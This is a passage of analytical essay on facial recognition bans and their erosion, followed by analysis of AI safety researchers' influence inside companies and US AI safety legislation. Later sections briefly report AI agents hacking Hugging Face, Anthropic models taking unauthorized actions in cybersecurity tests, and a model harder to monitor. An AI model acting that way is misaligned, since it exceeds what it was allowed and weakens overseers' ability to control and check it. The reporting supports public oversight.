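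Nearly all the local bans date from 2019 to 2021, and the main exception is Anchorage's, from 2023. Bans had less support among state legislators. Bills to ban or heavily restrict the technology failed in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to SDM's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021). States have since favored regulation over bans. By the end of 2024, fifteen states limited police use in some way, and Montana and Utah required a warrant, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025).

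### Virginia lifts its ban, and may have it back

Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021. Lawmakers voted to lift it the following March, and police could use the software again from 1 July 2022. Republicans had won the governorship and the lower house in the meantime, but Democrats also supported the change. In the Senate, 16 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted for it, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

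The rise in violent crime was probably not the only reason that cities and states reconsidered their bans, though Tracol thinks it was. Carrier Management (2022) also cites federal tests showing large gains in accuracy, and Virginia's new rules relied on those tests. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the software had to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a federal test, with minimal differences between races and sexes. The state police could use it for 14 purposes. They could not track anyone in real time or include a match in a warrant application, and an operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime.

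Hardly any local police departments in Virginia used face recognition after the ban ended. For its *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report*, the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services looked for departments that had reported using it in 2023 or 2024 and found none. It then surveyed 199 departments and got 154 usable answers. Of those, 151 said they had not used it, mostly because they lacked money or staff or had never thought about it. The other three admitted searches that they had not reported. The true figure could be higher, since a department might not count a search that another agency ran on its behalf. Still, there is little sign that the ban had stopped many local detectives from using face recognition.

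Lawmakers had also set the 2022 law to expire on 1 July 2026, and the *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists it among the acts expiring that year. When a temporary amendment lapses, the older text normally returns, so the 2021 ban probably applies to Virginia's local police again.

Vermont banned police use of face recognition in October 2020 and has loosened its ban less than some other places have. In 2021 it let officers search for a face in images they had lawfully seized while investigating the sexual exploitation of children.

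### New Orleans and the private camera network

New Orleans adopted its ban in December 2020, after police admitted hiding their use of face recognition from the council for years (EPIC, 2022). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes (POLICE Magazine, 2022). The new ordinance still prohibited police from using the software for general surveillance.

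Police went well beyond even these looser rules. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, Bryan Lagarde, collects video from more than 5,000 cameras, most on private property whose owners pay an annual fee. Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that he added live face recognition in 2022 to cope with the volume of video. Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025) reports that more than 200 cameras have this ability. When one matched a face to a watch list, the system alerted officers on their phones.

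The *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement in May 2025. It had run for two years and contributed to dozens of arrests, and police had not told the people arrested about it. The department said it had suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared. Supporters said the cameras had helped cause a sharp fall in crime, while the city's chief public defender objected that a private operator is not bound by the safeguards that apply to police (The Marshall Project (2025)).

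City leaders then considered changing the law to fit what police were doing. The proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first American city with an official live face recognition programme, according to Bolts. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, and his spokesperson cited a new state law on immigration enforcement and the need for further study (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)).

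Officers kept using the network anyway. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher obtained through public records requests. In November 2025 officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde, who told one detective that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA did not count as "use" of face recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but the emails are the department's own records.

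### Asking a neighbouring force

The Markup examined 17 bans in 2021 and found six with wording that might let police use results from other agencies or from businesses. Pittsburgh's ban, for example, did not apply to software that another police department shares. A councillor who voted for the ban said at the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition."

San Francisco police found a similar way round their ban. In 2020 they sent other agencies a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. A regional intelligence centre, which the city's ban does not cover, ran the picture through its face recognition software and sent back a name. Police said officers had already recognised the man. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies for at least five searches, none successful. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over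 facial recognition use* reports that the department admitted breaking the ban six times.

Austin had also barred its employees from using information obtained through face recognition, with some exceptions. Its police still made 13 requests to Leander, a nearby suburb, where an officer ran the pictures through Clearview AI and emailed back the results. Some of those searches led to arrests.

These breaches are serious, but they are few compared with the searches police run in a city without a ban. Tracol cites 22,000 searches by New York police between 2017 and 2021. New York has about ten times San Francisco's population, so at the same rate San Francisco's police would have run about 2,200. They could have hidden many searches and still have used the technology far less per resident than New York's police did. Part of the gap may exist because San Francisco's police relied little on the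 software before the ban.

### California's choice between a weak rule and none

When California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023, Phil Ting, a legislator who had co-sponsored it, proposed permanent rules for police use of the technology. The ACLU had worked with him on the moratorium but opposed his bill and backed a competing one that would have banned face recognition on body cameras until 2034 (Biometric Update).

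Ting's later bill, AB 1814, would have stopped police from relying on a match alone to make an arrest. The ACLU of Northern California responded that nearly all the known wrongful arrests had happened in places with that requirement. Laperruque, who supports regulation, also finds the rule weak, because officers can show a witness the matched photograph and treat the witness's agreement as separate evidence. He prefers a 2024 legal settlement in Detroit that requires police to find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo line-up.

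AB 1814 failed, and so did the replacement ban. By the start of 2025 California had gone two years with no statewide limit on police face recognition, though some cities, such as San Francisco, had their own bans. The ACLU may have been right that the bill would not have prevented any known wrongful arrest. It is harder to argue that Californians were better protected without it, unless its defeat made a stronger law more likely, and so far it has not led to one.

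### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised

Three companies announced their own limits on face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing. Each presented its decision partly as a response to Congress not having passed a law on the technology.

IBM moved first and made the broadest promise. It told members of Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software and that it opposed the software's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2023, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police. IBM said this did not conflict with its promise because the system would not scan crowds.

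Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for one year and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. In early 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects included an FBI plan to use Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its policy, which it said covered the comparison of faces in criminal investigations. The software also identifies objects and text in images.

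In 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition technology to American police departments until Congress passed a national law "grounded in human rights". The promise did not mention federal agencies. Congress has not passed such a law, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, for face recognition.

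All three promises have therefore outlasted Virginia's ban, at least in some form. They have had much less effect than a law would have, because police can buy from companies that never stopped selling. Clearview, which ran Leander's searches for Austin, built its business on police customers. A company can also reinterpret its own promise, as IBM did in Britain, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it.

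### The European Union's partial ban

European campaigners asked for more than most American cities did. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, began in 2020 and sought a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places across the EU. It fell far short of the million signatures that oblige the European Commission to respond to a citizens' proposal.

In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces and other human features in public places. More than 175 organisations, researchers and activists had demanded an outright ban that month, arguing that no safeguard could remove the danger. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit live identification in public without exceptions. National governments, which also had to agree, wanted their police to be able to use live identification.

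The resulting law, the AI Act of 2024, prohibits police from using live remote identification in public places, and the prohibition took effect in February 2025. Police may still use it for three purposes:

- to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

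A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and it can choose to allow none. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The Act does not apply to national security.

The prohibition also leaves out searches of recorded video, which the Act treats as risky but lawful. Police in 16 EU countries already searched images after the event, according to Tracol, so the ban mostly covers a practice that few forces used. The boundary between live and later searches is also unclear, because a search counts as live if it happens without "significant delay" and the Act does not define how long that is.

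In March 2025 Hungary's parliament outlawed events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners argued that this broke the AI Act. A government could reply that comparing photographs later the same day is not live identification. Under the Act's wording, whether that is correct might depend on how many hours had passed.

EDRi regards the Act as a partial ban with too many exceptions, and warns that governments could use the exceptions to legalise surveillance that had no clear legal basis before. American abolitionists made a similar complaint about oversight laws. But under the Act, a country that wants live face recognition now has to pass a law and defend it in public, which gives campaigners an opportunity most of them lacked in 2020. The Act also permits stricter national laws, and EDRi has urged campaigners to press their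 parliaments for them.

Enforcement has been a problem with older rules too. Tracol describes how the gendarmerie, a French national police force, used face recognition software to search video while investigating damage from riots in 2023, without the judicial approval that French law required. The software identified two people, but neither turned out to have done the damage.

### Crime, arrests and what the software adds

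The case for lifting a ban depends on the software solving crimes. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, which covered 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. Police forces adopted face recognition at different times, so the researchers compared changes in crime after a city adopted it with changes in cities that had not yet done so. They found that adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

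Their method removes fixed differences between cities and trends that all the cities share, but it cannot rule out that police forces made other improvements when they bought the software. The timing is also odd, because the earliest adopters had the largest benefits even though the software was poor in those years. Stanley recalls that Tampa tried live face recognition in 2001 and did not identify a single person in its police database. It is hard to see how software like that could have reduced homicide. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in 2022, found greater racial disparities in arrests in places where police used face recognition, so the evidence on arrests is mixed.

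Counts of searches measure less but are easier to interpret. Austrian police identified 83 suspects in 581 uses of their software, about one in seven. *Politico* reviewed New Orleans's first year under the 2022 ordinance and found 15 completed searches, six of which returned a match. Three of the six matches were wrong, and all but one of the 15 searches were for Black suspects. A tool that helps in one case in seven may be worth having for murder investigations, but these numbers are not evidence that a city without it would be much more dangerous.

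None of this measures the effects of the bans. In 2025 Tracol was still asking for an assessment of how far police had complied with them and what results they had produced. A researcher could compare how the share of violent crimes that police solved changed after a ban with how it changed in similar cities. But few of the cities with bans are large, and most of the bans passed during the pandemic and the rise in homicide that began in 2020, so the effects of the bans would be hard to separate from the effects of those events.

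### Federal agents

A city's ban binds only that city's employees. Federal agents can still scan faces on its streets. By 2019, the FBI could search 641 million photographs, including many from driving licences.

This has become much more important since immigration enforcement expanded in 2025. In June that year, 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from photographs the agents take on the spot. According to a government document that the site published later, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they were citizens. In Minnesota, agents photographed protesters and legal observers as well as the people they detained. Minneapolis had banned its own police from using face recognition in 2021, but the ban did not protect residents from federal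 agents.

Only Congress or the courts can stop federal use. Democrats in both houses reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, it would bar federal agencies from acquiring face recognition systems and withhold some grants from states that don't adopt bans too. Earlier versions failed to pass in 2021 and 2023, and this one needs Republican votes. But federal use has given local campaigners a new argument, since a city that builds a face database cannot be sure who will search it.

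### What made a ban hold

A law with an end date expires unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. California's moratorium lapsed because nobody could agree on a replacement. If Virginia's ban did return in 2026, it was because the law that had lifted it was also temporary.

City councils have also kept their bans more consistently than states have. New Orleans is the only one of the 24 places whose council clearly repealed a ban, and Tracol found 16 local bans still in force in 2025, although Springfield's moratorium was due to end that year. The difference is probably due more to politics than to how the bans were written. Most of these cities have had liberal majorities throughout, while control of Virginia's government changed. Voters can also loosen the rules around a ban. San Francisco's voters did so with Proposition E, which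 extends to face-scanning cameras, according to Kennedy (2024).

The reasons lawmakers gave for a ban seem to have mattered less to whether it lasted than abolitionists expected. Oakland's council relied heavily on the danger of misidentification when it passed its ban in 2019, and it has kept the ban even as the software has improved.

To stop evasion, a ban has to cover face recognition results as well as the software. Berkeley prohibits its employees from using information from face recognition whatever its source, and they must generally destroy any they receive by accident and record the incident. EFF found in 2022 that 12 of the 17 local bans it studied had no exemption for results from other agencies. Good wording did not prevent breaches in Austin, however. Those breaches, like the ones in San Francisco and New Orleans, came to light because reporters or residents obtained records,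 and there is much less to find if a police force keeps no log of its requests.

Someone also has to be able to act on those records. Oakland lets anyone sue over a violation, even if they can't prove that police scanned their own face. Portland, Maine, sets damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Minneapolis keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, which may be the strongest deterrent because a detective gains little from a search that could ruin the prosecution. Few other cities have copied this rule.

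Milwaukee's ban has almost none of these protections. In February 2026, more than 60 residents came to a hearing on police face recognition, where commissioners learned that officers had kept using the software while the department was still drafting a policy for it. The police chief banned it less than a day later (Holmes 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). The residents won faster than campaigners in almost any other city, but the ban is the chief's own directive and lasts only until he finishes the policy. The commission that questioned him could not stop him from lifting it, because the state legislature has taken away its power to make police policy.

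## Whether insiders change companies or are changed by them

Milwaukee's commissioners could question the police chief about face recognition but could not overrule him. Safety researchers at AI companies are often in a similar position, testing and warning while executives decide. Philip Selznick would have called this formal co-optation, which gives people a visible role without transferring power to them. Opponents of the companies suspect that the job also changes what the researchers think.

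A company can influence its critics by paying for their research, giving them access, choosing which of them to hire and controlling what they publish. It can also benefit from motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept arguments that suit us, because people like to believe their work does good.

### Funding and access

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies. Starting in the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for academic research that made them look responsible and helped them dispute the dangers of smoking. The Abdallas looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, and the same was true of professors who had written about ethics.

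This shows how common the money is, but the Abdallas did not test whether funded professors reached more favorable conclusions than unfunded ones. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions, but nobody has a comparable archive for AI.

Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a staff walkout at Google in 2018, pointed out in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that modern AI research needs data and computing power that only a few companies have. Academics who want to work on the most advanced systems have to get these from the companies. Her argument doesn't depend on bad intentions, since companies need not censor researchers who already know which questions might lose them their access. The same problem arises in AI safety, where independent testers rely on the companies they judge for access. Anthropic recognises this problem in its *Responsible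 Scaling Policy* (2026), which rules out external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and warns against teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, together with its board and the trust that oversees it.

Access can also take up critics' time without changing the companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with charities and academics. Access Now, an international digital rights group, was a member until it resigned in October 2020. It wrote that it had learned from the conversations but had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership did not support.

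The Partnership had done some critical work, including a 2019 report on the serious shortcomings of the risk scores that American courts use. The report did its founders little harm because the scores were not an important product for them. Access Now's departure does not seem to have harmed them much either, as the Partnership kept about 100 other members.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Google hired Timnit Gebru after she and Joy Buolamwini had embarrassed its competitors with the Gender Shades audit. She led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2019 they and several colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Companies across the industry adopted the idea, a bigger change in their habits than most outside critics have achieved. In its first scaling policy, for example, Anthropic promised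 to publish model cards.

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them, the prejudices in text from the internet and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says that it fired her.

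Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before the deadline and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those are ordinary complaints about a draft, which a journal would have handled by asking for revisions. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive apologised for the distress, and the company promised to change how it reviewed research, but Gebru did not get her job back. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had been looking for evidence of how it had treated Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

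Google failed to suppress "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which came out in March 2021, and the attempt made the paper far better known. But colleagues at Google who wanted to keep their jobs had learned that criticising an important product was risky, and we can't know how many papers they decided not to write as a result.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

Safety researchers inside a company also need resources that only its leaders can grant. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

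OpenAI's safety team never got the fifth of the company's computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to a fifth. One of the people said OpenAI had not made clear whether the team would get 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, Quartz reported. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had "to date", so the company could have kept it and still given safety a small and shrinking share. If a company's computing power grows fivefold, a fifth of the old total is only 4% of the new one.

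The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By that August, at least eight more people who had worked on long-term safety had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). The sources who said OpenAI broke its promise were anonymous and may have been disappointed, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly.

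In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI also required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting AI's future, refused to sign. After the report OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements. Anthropic now promises in its scaling policy that it will not use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

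### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best example for tracking a commitment over time because the company publishes every version. The 2023 version contained the promise to pause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

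| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | How rivals' behaviour counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities | Not an excuse, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked safeguards to keep the risk acceptable | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed the same threshold without them |
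| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its serious rivals had strong safeguards | They largely decide whether the promise applies |

Under the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in the two situations in the table. A delay would do Anthropic little harm in the first, and in the second its rivals would be accepting similar setbacks. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one rival is careless. Opponents worry most about that situation, and Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

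Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky and Carlsmith used the same reasoning to defend working at the company, and it may be right. But Anthropic could have reasoned this way in 2023, when it made the promise. It also wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the commitment before it had become hard to keep.

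Anthropic also made smaller changes. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Some later changes tightened its rules. The company now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and show most employees the full text. Staff can report breaches anonymously. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that rivals create, its board and its oversight trust must approve. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

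Anthropic has therefore replaced a promise about its actions with promises to disclose information. Employees and outsiders now have more evidence to use against a dangerous decision, but they can no longer point to a rule that forbids it.

### Hiring, and reasons to carry on

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks hiring is one of the main ways his company improves others. When candidates accept a job there because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no examples that an outsider could check, though companies competing for scarce researchers plausibly notice why they lose them.

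Shaya Zarkesh thinks the same kind of hiring causes a problem inside Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he agrees that the company hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would let others overtake it.

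Zarkesh says this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as desirable. Each step made sense to people who distrusted the alternatives. He adds that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of OpenAI and China, because the better its rivals look, the harder it is to justify racing them. He did not notice how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside.

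A former employee may want to believe that leaving was right, but Zarkesh's account is more persuasive than a general charge of selling out, because it does not require anyone to be greedy or dishonest and because the published policies show part of the change he describes. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices. Money may add to the pressure he describes. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the most of any company so far. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

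Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, describes many of his colleagues as terrified of the systems they were building. They felt trapped, because carrying on might mean taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. On this evidence, working at the company seems more likely to persuade people that nobody else can be trusted with AI, or that the race cannot be stopped, than that AI is safe.

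Benton thinks AI progress can be slowed. He would count it as a win if AI kept improving at today's pace, and he believes the technical tools to enforce such a limit can be built. But political will is missing, and so is legal protection, because companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust lawsuits. He doubts that political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing, so he joined METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

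### What employees obtained in 2026

Employees who stay can also act together, as they did repeatedly in 2026. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers not to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human control, according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon, which she considered too loose on both points.

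The July letter on slowing AI development, "Pacing the Frontier", had a warmer reception. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some employees did not feel safe signing by name. Yet Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

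Such quick approval could mean that the staff had won or that they had asked for little. They wanted help from the US government, and companies could agree without slowing down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI wondered whether that summer's training pauses were a success for the letter. The attacks by the companies' AI agents explain the pauses at least as well. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter.

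Employees have a clearer claim to some changes at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, and it backed bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes the researchers' influence to the fact that only a few people can build the best models, and companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. A person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

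Curi's argument, if right, complicates the advice that people worried about AI should take only safety jobs, because executives may fear losing a capabilities researcher more than they fear a safety researcher's warning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, but OpenAI denied this (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

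Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI was still making its rules for such work and that he had tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on limits to AI designs that people cannot monitor, and he said senior executives knew about this. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and opened a sensitive message by accident, which she said she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to the press.

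Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reasons to punish leaks, and one of the complaints against Mitchell at Google was similar. But the dismissals could have the effect the three describe even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Talking to outside auditors had been part of Korbak's and Balesni's work, and colleagues who do the same work now have to guess what contact is allowed. The three asked OpenAI to write clear rules for contact with outsiders and to keep Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

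OpenAI dismissed the employees three weeks after Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who kept their jobs at Anthropic, endorsed much of Jacob Coxon's warning. The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions, while OpenAI accused its employees of mishandling information. Still, it suggests that employees risk less by saying how great the danger is than by sharing the evidence for it.

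### What only insiders could do

Insiders have nevertheless achieved things that no campaigner could. Korbak's work gave METR access to the Hugging Face investigation. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had acted without permission during cybersecurity tests, and few outsiders would otherwise have learned of them. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Companies usually guard these figures closely. Zarkesh considers their publication an important concession, because companies that want to slow down together need a shared measure of how fast each is moving.

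Insiders can also delay a model before anyone else knows that it exists. In August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, perhaps the first time a leading company had publicly done so for that reason (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra a few weeks later, when researchers were already worried that it was harder to monitor than earlier models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Korbak had been working on the cause of that problem, and his team could find the danger but could not stop the release.

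Anthropic has made the largest sacrifice so far. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making and running more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

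No outside group has made a frontier company do as much. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the delay either, so the company did more after dropping its promise to pause than the promise had ever required. The delay is evidence for Carlsmith's view that it matters who runs these companies, but weaker evidence that safety staff can restrain them, because the chief executive made this choice and can reverse it. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents had made caution more valuable to a company about to sell shares. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

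Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company says about its own restraint. When OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Part of that pause had probably already happened when Anthropic was explaining why it did not need one. Anthropic had been more cautious than it said, but a company could hide recklessness in the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, wants slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify.

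Anthropic has since let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its own staff. The evaluators could tell the public whether the next delay is real, if they can publish what they find and Anthropic cannot remove them for it.

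## What AI safety laws owe to cooperation and to pressure

A company that gives evaluators access can withdraw it unless a law forbids doing so. American lawmakers have been trying to write such laws since 2024. AI companies helped draft several of the bills and lobbied to weaken most of them, so it is often hard to tell who deserves credit for what passed.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 with the backing of AI safety groups. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and would have required their developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Early versions would also have created a state agency to oversee developers, made them certify their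 compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone got hurt.

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. By late summer OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with venture capital firms and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

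Anthropic chose to negotiate. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes at length a December 2026 post in which Amodei described his part. He thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of the letter asking the legislature for amendments, and called Governor Gavin Newsom. In August 2024 Wiener accepted many of the changes. He dropped the new agency and the perjury penalty, and let the attorney general sue only after harm had happened or when it was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

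Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Anthropic's amendments did not address that objection. We can be fairly sure that negotiation weakened the bill, because the main changes match what Anthropic had asked for. There is much less evidence that the negotiation brought the bill closer to becoming law, though Newsom may have had reasons he did not give.

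### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, around those ideas. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September 2025. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

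That June, New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

| Bill | Releasing a dangerous model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for a repeat |
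| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, $30 million for a repeat |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | No ban, but developers must follow their published plans | $1 million per violation |
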